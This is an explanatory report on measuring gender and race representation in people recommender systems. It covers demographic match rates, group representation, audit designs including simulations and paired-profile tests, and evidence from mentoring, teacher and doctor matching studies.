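# Gender and race representation in recommender systems: how matching between users and recommended people is evaluated

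## What representation and matching mean when a system recommends people

A people recommender suggests people to a user, such as mentors for a student, candidates for an employer, accounts to follow, or possible dates. The term also covers systems that suggest content identified with particular people, like posts on a social network or papers by scholars. The gender and racial makeup of a recommended list can matter both to the user who reads it and to the people who might have appeared on it.

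Some auditors check whether the recommended people share the user's gender or race. Others check whether women, or Black candidates, appear in some intended proportion regardless of who the user is, so the same list can pass one test and fail the other.

### How a people recommender works

LinkedIn's Premium Browsemaps is a panel on members' profile pages that suggests other paying members to look at. Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it from inside the company in *PAIR*. Simple filters on location, industry, seniority and language first narrow the membership. A retrieval model then picks about 100 of the remaining profiles. These are the candidate pool, the people a system retrieves as eligible before ranking them. A second model scores and ranks the 100, and the page displays the top four. The first k places of a ranked list are called the top k.

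The retrieval model represents each member as an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that a language model produces from the member's profile text (jobs, education, skills, languages and so on). The system adds a weighted blend of the embeddings of the ten profiles the user clicked most recently to the user's own embedding, then looks for members whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the sum. To train the model, the developers used logs to match each profile a user had clicked with three the user had not clicked, preferring ones that the panel had displayed in the same session. The model learned to give the clicked profile the higher score. In a live experiment, the new model's click-through rate was 7.5% higher than that of the model it replaced.

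The ranking model can score only the people whom retrieval returns. If a seniority filter removes more women than men, adjusting the ranking cannot restore the women it removed. The training data are also limited, because users can click only on people whom an earlier version of the system displayed. Shangguan and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits this selection bias, and they leave the resulting feedback loops to future work. The profile fields they list do not include gender or race, but colleges, languages and recent clicks can all correlate with both, so the recommendations may still vary with gender and race.

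Other platforms use the same broad design. *GiGL* (2025), an account of Snapchat's software for learning from networks, describes a system that suggests friends by retrieving candidates and then ranking them. Retrieval used to work mainly by following links outward from each user through the network. This method will tend to reproduce any existing homophily, the tendency of people to connect with members of their own group more often than they would by chance. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how X builds a user's For You feed. The system gathers about 1,700 posts, scores them by predicted engagement, filters out those that are old, already seen or unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements.

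### What users and recommended people stand to gain or lose

Researchers often call people who receive recommendations "consumers" and those who supply the recommended items "providers". Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, point out that in dating or job matching the same person can be a consumer or a provider, and that a recommendation succeeds only if both sides accept it. Following someone on a social network is different because the followed person does not have to agree.

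A good list gives the user a useful contact, while a poor one wastes the user's time or hides somebody better. The people on the list get exposure, which is the attention they can expect from their position and which decreases further down the list. LinkedIn reports the resulting profile visits in "Who viewed your profile" notifications, which it uses to persuade subscribers that their membership is worth paying for. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) notes that exposure tends to go to people who already have plenty of it. Exposure can also become excessive. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the example of a highly qualified person whom a system recommends for every suitable job, and who leaves the site because they get too many messages.

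Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, observe that evaluation has dealt almost exclusively with the experience of the person receiving recommendations. Research that uses gender also focuses mainly on users. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, coded 598 papers on search and recommendation and found 73 that used a gender variable. The variable chiefly described users in 52 of those papers, and it described the people who supplied the recommended items in only five. An auditor needs gender data on both groups to check whether users and recommended people match. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) also warns that making recommendations equally accurate for all groups of users can easily conflict with giving underrepresented creators equitable exposure.

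### Four goals behind the word "representation"

Suppose a mentoring site shows a woman ten mentors, three of them women, from a candidate pool that is 30% women.

If the goal is demographic match, the measure is the match rate, which is the share of recommended people who have the same recorded gender, race or both as the user. For gender, the woman's match rate is 30%, while a man who receives the same ten names has a match rate of 70%. The match rate therefore depends on the user as well as the list. Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, treat demographic match as a form of inclusion, which they define as how well the results represent the individual user.

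Group representation is the share of recommended people who belong to a group, which an auditor compares with a benchmark share. It uses no information about the user. A list with three women in ten is exactly proportional if the benchmark is a candidate pool that is 30% women, but two women short if the benchmark is equal numbers. Using the candidate pool as the benchmark can hide an earlier loss. If half of the site's mentors are women but a seniority filter cuts their share to 30% before ranking, the list matches the pool but underrepresents women relative to the site's mentors.

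*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) compares researchers whose papers three language models recommended with the real population of authors. The gender mix was almost identical in both groups, with men predominating. The models therefore did well by a proportional standard but badly by a standard of equal numbers.

Variety within the list is a looser aim because it sets no share that a group ought to reach. Mitchell and colleagues use "heterogeneity" for variety of any kind and keep "diversity" for closeness to a target distribution over socially important characteristics such as gender and race. The ten mentors include both women and men, so the list has some gender variety. It would still have some if only one of them were a woman, or if all ten worked for the same employer.

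The remaining goal is that recommendations should not depend on the user's gender or race. The site meets this goal for the woman and the man in the example, since they received the same list. Across many users, the goal can be read in two ways. The narrower reading is that a woman and a man who behave identically should see the same people, while the broader one is that women as a group and men as a group should see similar lists. If women click on women mentors more often than men do, a system that ignores gender and bases its recommendations on clicks will satisfy the narrower reading but not the broader one.

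These goals conflict as a matter of arithmetic. Where the labels are only "woman" and "man", the match rates of a woman and a man who see the same list always add up to 100%, so they are equal only when half the list is women. With a pool that is 30% women, the site cannot give everyone the same list, keep that list proportional, and give women and men equal match rates. (A user whose recorded gender is neither has a match rate of zero on this list, a case that drops out of most of the papers Pinney and colleagues reviewed, since they treat gender as binary.)

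Perfect matching can also leave some mentors with more requests to answer. If a pool has 30 women and 70 men as mentors, and 100 users, half of them women, each receive ten names of their own gender, each group of mentors fills 500 places. Each woman would appear on about 17 lists on average, and each man on about seven. Women would hold half of all places while making up 30% of the pool, so each would get more exposure and more requests than a man would.

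An evaluation also needs to check gender and race together. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a Black woman who searches for films and gets results where half the films star Black men and half star white women. Each film matches her on only one attribute. The mentor list can fail in the same way. If its three women are all white and its two Black mentors are both men, a Black woman has a gender match rate of 30%, a race match rate of 20% and a joint match rate of zero.

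People seem to perceive some difference between a match and a diverse set, though not a clear one. Mitchell and colleagues asked online workers to compare sets of stock photographs of people in eight occupations, and kept 491 valid responses. Respondents rated sets built to be inclusive but not diverse as more inclusive than diverse, as the definitions predict. They also rated sets built to be diverse but not inclusive as more inclusive than diverse, by a smaller margin. That second result came largely from men, while women tended to rate those sets as equally inclusive and diverse.

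### Four kinds of audit and what they can show about cause

Several different systems could produce a list in which three of the ten recommended people are women. Auditors gather evidence from company logs, collected live results, paired-profile tests and simulation, and these methods differ most in what they can establish about cause. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) also includes reading the source code in a standard list of audit designs, but few auditors get the chance. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 audits in which only one study inspected source code, and that study did not concern a recommender. When they read X's published code, they found 13 places where the live system relies on models, services or settings missing from the release.

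Company logs record what a system displayed and what users did next, and they can include the candidate pool, which outsiders rarely see. On their own, logs show only correlations. Pinney and colleagues describe an internal Spotify audit in which recommendations contained a slightly higher proportion of women artists than listeners' own choices did. When listeners were recommended more women, they also tended to seek out more music by women later. The recommendations may have changed their habits, or listeners who were already becoming more interested in women artists may have been recommended more of them for that reason. A company can settle such a question by randomizing. LinkedIn's experiment randomly split users between two retrieval models and kept the same ranking model for both, so the change in retrieval caused the difference in clicks. The reported outcomes were clicks, subscription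 retention, page speed and coverage, with no breakdown by gender or race. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now gives vetted researchers a right to some non-public data from the largest platforms.

An auditor without inside access can collect live results by querying the system or asking users to donate what they saw. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits, found that automated collection was the most common method, used in 30 of them. Collected results show what the system delivered and how that compares with a benchmark, but not why the system delivered it. From the mentor list alone, an auditor could not tell whether the system ranked a pool that is 30% women neutrally or pushed women down in a pool that is half women. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) notes that donated data capture the most natural behavior,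 but they do not let a researcher set up a controlled comparison.

A paired-profile test does. The auditor gives the system two users who are identical except for gender or race and compares what each one sees. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, write the quantity of interest as

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

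where Y is an outcome, such as the share of women among the people on display, s₁ and s₀ are two versions of the signal the platform can see, such as a woman's name and a man's, and π is a fixed rule for how the user behaves. Comparisons of real women with real men usually change s and π together, which mixes the platform's response to gender with its response to behavior.

To hold π constant, Morosini and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, operate 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. Each of 14 written personas had 80 accounts. Of these, 20 kept the baseline profile, and three other groups of 20 each changed one signal, which was the location, the age or the gender implied by the display name. Averaged over all personas, gender had no significant effect on any of six measures, including how much political and toxic content the For You feed added. Opposite effects in different personas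 may cancel out in these averages. Of 252 estimates, one for each combination of persona, signal and measure, 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis of no effect for all six measures. The researchers call this persona-level analysis exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

The experiment is good evidence about cause, within limits. It measured the kind of posts shown, not the gender or race of the people who posted them. It did not vary race, and nobody outside X can confirm that the platform infers gender from a display name. All the accounts were new, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, cautions that new accounts may not reveal how a system treats people with a long history. Results also go out of date. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier fake-account audits of TikTok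 more than three years later, watching a video had the strongest influence on recommendations, whereas one of the earlier studies had found that following an account did. Choosing a different metric also produced completely different findings.

A simulation lets researchers control every condition, but it replaces the platform with a model. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) started from a sample of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on the current network, suggested three new people to a random fifth of the users, and added the links that the simulated users accepted. They measured homophily as the share of a group's links that stay inside the group, minus the group's share of the population. In the original network, the minority made up 30% of users and had a homophily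 of 0.42, so 72% of its links went to its own members.

The simulations changed one feature at a time, so differences in exposure could be attributed to homophily, group size or the choice of algorithm. A sufficiently homophilic minority gained a disproportionate share of exposure under every recommender tested, while a minority that linked mostly to outsiders received less than its share. In both groups, some recommenders eventually directed most new links to a few very popular users. These are causal findings about the model, in which people never drop a link or make one without a recommendation. The groups in the original network were age groups, divided at 16, and the other networks were made by relabeling users and rewiring their links. Whether women or a racial minority would gain or lose exposure on a real platform depends on how homophilic those groups are there, and on how closely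 the platform's users and algorithm resemble the simulated ones.

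## Deciding whether matching by gender or race helps the user

A high match rate does not show that users benefit, so an auditor needs some evidence of benefit before treating demographic match as a goal. Many colleges have already adopted this goal. *Does Information Affect Homophily?* (Gallen and Wasserman, 2022) found that all but two of the top 50 colleges and universities in the U.S. News ranking hosted a mentoring program for women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Of the 24 programs that described how they pair people, 19 matched women students with women mentors.

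### Arguments for and against matching

One argument for matching is that people need role models from their own group. *Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts* (Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta, 2022) draws on the stereotype inoculation model, which holds that contact with successful people from one's own group protects a person against stereotypes that cast doubt on their ability. Contact with successful women may therefore make a woman in a mostly male engineering course feel more confident and more certain that she belongs there. However, not every student relies on a role model. *Diversity in Software Engineering Education* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 89 software students in which 64% said that no particular person had influenced their choice of field.

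A match may also make it easier to trust someone, or give access to knowledge that outsiders lack. Women already working in a field may know of barriers that their male colleagues have not noticed. Wu and colleagues cite research on MBA students in which women with a close circle of women advisers were more successful in getting high-ranked jobs. Those women also had men in their networks, so the research supports including some matches in a list but not filling the list with them. *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers* (Gershenson, Hart and colleagues, 2022) reviews work by education scholars who propose that Black teachers are better at reading Black students' behavior and use cultural references that the students recognize.

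The first objection to matching is that it can rely on stereotypes. If a site recommends female mentors to women because women seem more approachable, it applies a belief about the average woman to every female mentor. That belief may also be exaggerated. Gallen and Wasserman cite psychological research in which women were somewhat more socially sensitive than men, but people overestimated the gap.

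Matching can also narrow a user's network. On the earlier example site with 30 women and 70 men as mentors, a woman who sees only women never learns about 70 of the 100 people who might help her. Matching also sends extra requests to mentors who are already scarce, and the shortage can be severe for race. Gershenson and colleagues estimate that US schools would need to hire roughly 250,000 Black teachers to make the teaching workforce representative.

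Each added requirement also leaves fewer mentors to choose from. If ten of the 100 mentors work in the student's preferred occupation, and the share of women among them is the same as on the whole site, three of the ten will be women. A student who insists on a woman in that occupation may have to accept a mentor with less time or less relevant experience.

### How ratings changed women's preference for women mentors

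Gallen and Wasserman tested whether students want a demographic match for its own sake. They first analyzed 3,374 career-related conversations that students started on an online platform connecting them with alumni at eight colleges and universities. They inferred gender from first names. They measured demographic match in the contacts students chose, rather than in a list that a system recommended.

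Male students sent a third of their messages to female mentors. For female students, the share was 19 percentage points higher. After adjustment for school, major, graduation year and the mentor's occupation, the difference was 12 points, making women 36% more likely than men to message a female mentor.

Contacting women mentors seemed to put women students at a disadvantage. Male mentors answered 67% of messages from women students, and women mentors were about eight percentage points less likely to answer, a relative difference of 12%. Their replies were similar in length. Women mentors had not received more messages than men, so a heavier load of requests does not explain the difference.

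These records cannot show that gender itself attracted the students, who may have learned other things about the mentors from an online search. Gallen and Wasserman therefore surveyed 834 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, between November 2021 and January 2022. Each student chose between two invented mentors 30 times. The profiles varied at random in occupation, time available, graduation year, whether the mentor had been a first-generation college student, and gender, which the name conveyed. To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised students advice on finding mentors, based on their choices.

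The researchers randomly assigned 436 of the students to see only these basic profiles. The other 398 also saw ratings of one, three or five stars from an invented former mentee for knowledge of job opportunities, friendliness and personalized advice. Because the ratings were random, female and male mentors had equally good ratings on average.

To express the preference for a woman as a trade-off, Gallen and Wasserman calculated

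W = β(woman) / β(occupation)

where β(woman) is the change in the probability of choosing a mentor when the profile switches from a man to a woman, and β(occupation) is the change when the mentor's occupation switches to the one the student prefers. Among women who saw no ratings, the values were 0.093 and 0.335, so W was 0.28. The researchers interpret this as a willingness to give up the preferred occupation 28% of the time in order to get a woman. That interpretation assumes that preferences add up in a linear way. In the pairs that forced a direct choice between a woman and the preferred occupation, women students made the trade 21% of the time. Men's willingness to make the same sacrifice for a male mentor was only 5%.

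Among women who saw ratings, W fell from 0.28 to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.15, so these women may still have a modest preference, but the drop is clear.

The students' explanations fit this result. Half of the women said a mentor's gender mattered to them, compared with 10% of the men. Of those women, 85% said women mentors were friendlier or easier to talk to, 53% said they gave better personalized advice, and only 9% thought they knew more about job opportunities. Ratings from male mentees reduced the female students' preference for women mentors as much as ratings from female mentees did.

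Seeing ratings did not remove every preference for a match. First-generation college students were willing to give up their preferred occupation for a first-generation mentor 52% of the time when they saw no ratings and 78% of the time when they did, a difference that is not statistically significant. Because this preference persisted, it is unlikely that the ratings just distracted students from the rest of the profile.

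The survey did not vary the mentors' race, so it cannot show whether ratings would also replace a preference for a mentor of the same race. Its participants came from one university and chose between fictional mentors. Only 23 were nonbinary, too few to analyze separately. On a real site, new mentors would have no ratings, and mentees might rate women and men by different standards. The survey also measured which mentors students preferred, not which would have helped them more.

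### What a recommender would learn from those choices

Click data record whom a user chose but not why. If women on a mentoring site often click on women, a model trained on those clicks will learn to show them more women, even if they were looking for someone approachable and used gender as a clue. The resulting clicks then enter the next round of training data as further evidence that women prefer to be matched with women. The same users might click differently if the site displayed ratings, so any preference for a match that an auditor finds in the logs depends partly on what the page displayed.

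Message logs can misrepresent users' preferences. On the alumni platform, men sent two-thirds of their messages to men, who made up 54% of the alumni, yet in the survey they had almost no preference for male mentors. Gallen and Wasserman conclude that traits missing from the observational analysis probably account for much of the apparent homophily. A model trained on those messages could learn to favor men for users who were actually interested in a mostly male occupation.

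A model trained to predict replies instead of clicks could rank women mentors lower, because they answered women students less often. That would reduce both the match rate for women users and women's group representation. Neither clicks nor replies measure whether the mentor helped.

Gallen and Wasserman suggest that a program could screen mentors on quality instead of matching on gender, and they compare the two policies in a simple model. Matching raises the average quality of a female student's mentors if female mentors are, on average, better for her. Screening raises it by removing every mentor below a threshold. If quality is normally distributed, removing the worst fifth of mentors raises the average by about 0.35 standard deviations, so matching does equally well only if the average female mentor is better than the average mentor by that much. Screening would keep 80 of the site's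 100 mentors available, whereas matching would leave a woman with 30. Matching can still be the better policy where information on quality is expensive to collect or where screening would discourage people from volunteering.

### Effects on education and health

People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them, so the more important evidence comes from experiments that assigned people to a mentor, teacher or doctor and measured the outcomes. Wu and colleagues recruited 150 women starting engineering studies at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They randomly assigned 52 to a female mentor, 51 to a male mentor and 47 to no mentor. The mentors were older engineering students, and the pairs typically met four times during the first year. The researchers followed the women until a year after graduation.

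| Outcome | Woman mentor | Male mentor | No mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering internship | 82% | 65% | 61% |
| Engineering degree | 79% | 71% | 66% |
| Degree in any STEM field | 92% | 78% | 81% |

Comparing the first two columns shows whether matching helped, while the third shows only whether having a mentor helped. The difference in STEM degrees between women with female mentors and those with male mentors was just significant (p = 0.046), but the difference in internships was not (p = 0.077). The groups did not differ significantly in engineering degrees or grades. Confidence in engineering declined over the years among women with a male mentor or none, but held steady among those with a female mentor. Emotional well-being showed a similar pattern, with stronger statistical evidence of a difference between the two mentored groups (p = 0.001).

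The experiment had about 50 women in each group, and several results were close to the threshold for significance, so it needs repeating on a larger scale, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It also included no male mentees. The women who volunteered as mentors may have been better mentors than the men, in which case male students would have benefited from them too. Wu and colleagues did not measure the mentors' own success, which might have helped to test this explanation.

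*How Effective Are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 19,451 students in 98 high schools in the Paris region. A random half of the classes received a single one-hour visit from one of 56 women who worked in science. Among girls in grade 12, the final year, the visits raised enrollment in selective STEM programs by 3.1 percentage points, from 11%, and enrollment in male-dominated STEM programs by 3.4 points, from 17%. High achievers in mathematics accounted for most of the increase. The visits had no detectable effect on whether grade 10 students chose the science track, and they did not improve academic performance or reported taste for science in either grade.

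These results are good evidence that meeting a woman scientist can influence girls' choices, but weaker evidence that the match in gender mattered. No class received a visit from a male scientist, so a man might have had the same effect. The effects on boys were small and not statistically significant, but the researchers could not reject the possibility that girls and boys responded equally.

Breda and colleagues also found that visitors employed by L'Oréal, the cosmetics company whose foundation ran the program, increased girls' enrollment in selective STEM programs more than young academic researchers did. The most effective visitors gave a positive picture of scientific careers without dwelling on the shortage of women. Overall, the visits made students more aware of that shortage and more likely to agree that women dislike science and face discrimination in scientific jobs. A recommender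 for science role models, like the one covered later among the education audits, might therefore do better to describe a scientist's work than to present her mainly as one of the few women in her field.

The best long-run evidence on race concerns teachers. Gershenson and colleagues used a Tennessee class-size experiment that randomly assigned students and teachers to classrooms from kindergarten to grade 3. Black students who had at least one Black teacher in those years were nine percentage points (13%) more likely to finish high school and six points (19%) more likely to enroll in college than Black students of the same age in the same school who had none. Nearly all of the extra enrollment was at two-year colleges, and the researchers could not determine whether more students completed a degree.

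This experiment included a comparison that Wu and colleagues lacked. If Black teachers were simply better teachers, white students assigned to them should have benefited too, but the researchers found no significant long-run effect on those students, whose test scores were lower in the short run. The benefit to Black students also remained after the researchers adjusted for the Black teachers' greater experience. Some students did not stay in their assigned classes, and data on high school completion are missing for many. Nonexperimental records from North Carolina showed similar results, which makes those flaws a less likely explanation for the findings. The North Carolina effects were stronger when teacher and student shared both race and gender, which is another reason to measure joint matches.

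Gershenson and colleagues could not establish why the teachers made a difference. They found some signs of a role-model effect, but higher expectations or different ways of teaching could also have contributed. A year in a classroom involves far more contact than seeing a recommended profile, so we should not expect a people recommender to have effects this large.

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, tested a much shorter encounter. In Oakland, California, they randomly assigned Black men to a Black or a non-Black male doctor, and recorded which preventive services the men selected before and after meeting him. The two groups selected similar numbers of services before the meeting, but afterward the men with a Black doctor were much more likely to select each service, especially the invasive ones. J-PAL, a poverty research center, reports in its summary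 *Matching Provider Race to Increase Take-up of Preventive Health Services* that 60% of men with a non-Black doctor agreed to a body mass index measurement, and that having a Black doctor raised that share by 16 percentage points.

The effects on invasive tests were larger. *How Greater Diversity in the Physician Workforce Would Reduce Racial Health Disparities* (2018), in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, covers the working-paper version, in which Black doctors raised the uptake of diabetes screening by 47% and of cholesterol screening by 72%. The men were also 29% more likely to talk to Black doctors about other health problems, which fits the argument about trust. The researchers extrapolated from the men's choices in the clinic, rather than from recorded deaths, to project that Black doctors could reduce the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and white men by 19%.

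A researcher who had recorded only the men's choices before the consultation would have concluded that the doctor's race made no difference. Evaluating a recommender by profile clicks can likewise miss a benefit that develops in conversation, because users click before any meeting.

### What publication records can show about mentors

Publication records cover far more mentoring relationships than experiments do, but they rarely show who mentored whom. In November 2020, AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan reported that junior women researchers with a higher share of women among their mentors tended to have lower impact later. They counted senior co-authors in the same discipline and institution as mentors. Garmire (2021) objected in *Mentorship is not co-authorship* that a senior co-author may never have guided the junior one.

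*Nature Communications* asked three experts to review the paper, and they confirmed readers' criticisms of how it identified mentors and measured the quality of mentoring. AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan withdrew the paper about a month after publication (retraction note, 2020), so it is not evidence against matching. The journal's editorial, *Regarding mentorship* (2020), adds that readers had objected in particular to the suggestion that mentors of the opposite gender might help to raise women's status in science.

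Later work that found the opposite has some of the same weaknesses. Campbell, Roberge and Browning (2025), in *A Novel Bibliometric Algorithm Unveils the Prevalence and Significance of Gender Match*, also inferred mentors from co-authorship, for about 2.4 million mentees in 38 countries. When they checked the method against British thesis records, it identified the correct supervisor for 77% of the students it had assigned a mentor. Women with women mentors later scored slightly higher on a combined measure of publications, citations and co-authors than women with male mentors. In Canada, women mentees contributed 0.7% less than their expected share to women mentors' scores and 2.8% less to male mentors' scores.

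The pattern recurred in nearly every country and field, but it is a correlation and may arise because stronger students choose different mentors. The data also exclude anyone who did not later publish at least two papers independently of their mentor, so they would omit much of any effect that women mentors have on whether women stay in research.

### How the people in image results affect viewers

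The people a system shows can affect a user who never contacts any of them. *An Image of Society* (2021) describes two studies of the photographs that image searches return for common occupations. The first compared how often groups appeared in the results with their share of the US workforce. In an occupation where half of the workers were women, women made up about 42% of the people in the results. Where 22% of the workers were people of color, people of color made up 16% of the people in the results.

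In the second study, participants saw search results with different proportions of women and people of color, then described their impressions of the occupation and how much they felt they would belong in it. Both the gender mix and the racial mix affected their responses, as did the participants' own gender and race. The same page can therefore affect two viewers differently, which gives auditors a reason to examine whether the people shown match the viewer, as well as how each group is represented. Participants could not contact the people in the photographs, so the experiment cannot show whether a stronger sense of belonging would lead a user to approach a mentor or apply for a job.

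Other experiments have measured viewers' beliefs about who does a job. Three studies by Vlasceanu and Amodio, summarized by the Institute for Public Relations, used fake search results for little-known professions, with about 130 participants each. People who saw a more even gender mix were more likely to think that women dominated the profession, and chose to hire more women. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Guilbeault found that searching for images instead of text strengthened people's gender associations, and that some of the bias remained three days later.

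User satisfaction is an unreliable check on these effects. Kay, Matuszek and Munson found in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* that people rated results higher when they agreed with the stereotype of an occupation. A system tuned to such ratings could learn to exaggerate the stereotype.

### A test for choosing the goal

Before making demographic matching a goal, an auditor can ask whether users want it, whether it improves an outcome they care about, and whether better information would help them just as much. Auditors can measure whether users want a match more reliably with a randomized choice survey than with logs, because the survey varies gender or race independently of the other traits in a profile.

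A platform could answer the remaining questions with a single experiment. It would randomly give each user either the ordinary list or one with more demographic matches, and separately randomize whether the profiles include ratings. If Y is the average outcome, such as the share of users who are still meeting their mentor after six months, the two effects to compare are

Effect without ratings = Y(matched, no ratings) − Y(ordinary, no ratings)

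Effect with ratings = Y(matched, ratings) − Y(ordinary, ratings)

If matching helps only when ratings are absent, the site can show ratings and avoid placing extra demands on scarce mentors. If matching helps with or without ratings, it provides something that ratings do not. If it helps in neither case, a higher match rate is no reason to call the system better. The site should run the comparison separately for each trait and group of users, since gender and first-generation status had opposite results in the same survey. It should also record how many requests each mentor receives, because users may be benefiting from the unpaid work of a few people.

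When users want matches that make no measurable difference, an optional filter respects their choice without imposing it on everyone. When a match helps people who did not ask for one, as may have happened in Oakland, the site has a reason to suggest matches by default, subject to the legal limits on matched mentoring. Whether matching helps users does not settle what group representation should be. Even if women gain nothing from seeing women, a system that pushes women mentors down its lists still reduces their exposure, and may give users of every gender a false idea of who works in the field.

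## Measuring whether recommended people match the user

The simplest measure of demographic match scores each recommended person 1 if they share the user's recorded attribute and 0 if they do not. The average over the list is the match rate. It does not measure how useful the recommended people are to the user, and it depends heavily on who was available to recommend.

### Scoring one person against the user

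Mitchell and colleagues call this score representativeness and write it as an indicator:

rep(i, p) = 1 if a(i) = a(p), and 0 otherwise

Here i is the recommended person, p is the user, and a is an attribute such as gender. In their worked example, they multiply the indicator by a relevance score between 0 and 1 to get an inclusion score:

inclusion = relevance × rep

A woman mentor with a relevance of 0.9 would add 0.9 to a woman student's total, while a woman in an unrelated field with a relevance of 0.1 would add only 0.1. The weighting stops a system from improving its score by filling the list with women who cannot help the student. However, relevance usually has to be estimated using a proxy, such as the system's own predictions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that errors in the proxy may affect some people more than others. If a system underrates women engineers, the weighted score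 will undercount matches with them. An auditor can check for this by also reporting the unweighted match rate.

For graded attributes such as skin tone and age, a closeness score can replace the yes-or-no indicator. Mitchell and colleagues use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types from lightest to darkest, and subtract a sixth of a point for each step between the user and the person in the image. For age, they subtract a hundredth of a point for each year of difference. The skin-tone score does not measure whether race matches, since people of the same recorded race can have very different skin tones.

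Scores can also be negative, down to −1, when the user would find a portrayal stereotypical. Mitchell and colleagues leave that judgment to the person looking at the results. For example, if a search for work clothes returns only pink clothes for women, a woman's reaction may depend on whether she likes pink. Demographic labels don't include this information, so an auditor who wants negative scores has to ask users for them. The sign can also depend on the query. If someone searches for "jerks" and sees only people like themselves, a high match isn't inclusive, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by a measure of how positive or negative the query is.

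### How the aggregation rule changes the result

A list contains several people, each with several attributes, so the auditor has to choose how to combine the scores. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this choice with a 70-year-old woman with skin type 6 who searches for "scientist". The system must show her two of three equally relevant images, each of one woman.

| Scientist in the image | Gender score | Skin score | Age score |
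|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 31, skin type 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Aged 23, skin type 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Aged 47, skin type 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

They compare three rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision. The utilitarian rule averages the scores in a set, and the egalitarian rule uses the lowest score. The Nash rule uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, so one low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average.

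| Pair of images | Average | Lowest score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 31 and 23 | 0.77 | **0.53** | 0.75 |
| Ages 31 and 47 | **0.79** | 0.50 | **0.76** |
| Ages 23 and 47 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The 31-year-old is in the winning pair under every rule, but the second person depends on the rule. The 47-year-old is much closer to the user in age than the 23-year-old, and under the average this outweighs the greater difference in skin tone. The egalitarian rule uses only the worst score, which is the 47-year-old's 0.50 for skin tone, so it selects the 23-year-old instead.

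This disagreement also depends on the scales. Dividing age differences by 100 makes one step in skin type count as much as an age difference of about 17 years. If the auditor divided by 60 instead, the 23-year-old's age score would drop to 0.22, and the pair aged 31 and 47 would win under all three rules. An auditor who reports an inclusion score therefore needs to publish the scales along with the rule.

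When each mentor in a list scores 0 or 1, the average is the only one of the three rules that works well for combining scores across people. A woman's lowest score and geometric mean would both be zero whether one of her ten mentors was a man or all ten were. The geometric mean is also unsuitable when some scores are negative. The education audits covered later also use averages, namely matching accuracy for role models and mean share for universities.

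Mitchell and colleagues' perception study tested the ideas behind these scores, not the formulas. A set's rating was the percentage of comparisons in which respondents chose it as more diverse or more inclusive. Sets designed to be both inclusive and diverse won most often on both questions, and sets designed to be neither won least often. Women rated the inclusive but not diverse sets as substantially more inclusive than diverse, which supports treating a match as separate from variety. But the two ratings overlapped heavily, and the sets were designed to differ. We cannot tell from the study whether anyone would notice the difference between 0.53 and 0.50, or which aggregation rule best matches people's judgments.

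### Subtracting the matches that chance would produce

A raw match rate is misleading when groups differ in size. Women make up 30% of the mentoring site's pool, so picking mentors at random would give men an average match rate more than twice that of women, even though random selection ignores gender.

Fabbri and colleagues subtract a group's share of the population when they measure homophily, and the same correction works for recommendations:

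excess match = match rate − the group's share of the candidate pool

If women make up 30% of the pool but 45% of the people recommended to women, their excess is 15 points. Men make up the other 70% of the pool, so a match rate of 70% gives them an excess of zero. A negative excess means that users see fewer people of their own group than they would by chance. The possible range depends on the group's size. On this site, women's excess can range from −30 to 70 points and men's from −70 to 30, so an excess of 15 points is half the maximum for men but only about a fifth of the maximum for women.

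An excess for one group does not prove that the system is matching, because it may be showing more women to everybody. The auditor also needs to calculate the excess for men.

| Women in lists shown to women | Women in lists shown to men | Women's excess | Men's excess | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 45% | +15 | −15 | 0 |
| 45% | 30% | +15 | 0 | 15 |
| 45% | 15% | +15 | +15 | 30 |

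When everyone sees 45% women, the system has raised women's group representation without matching at all, and the two excesses cancel out. With two groups and a shared pool, the sum always equals the share of women shown to women minus the share shown to men:

(W₁ − s) + [(1 − W₀) − (1 − s)] = W₁ − W₀

where W₁ and W₀ are the shares of women in the lists that women and men receive, and s is the share of women in the pool. Since s drops out, an outside auditor who cannot see the pool can still measure how strongly the lists vary with the user's gender. The auditor needs s only to tell whose lists depart from chance.

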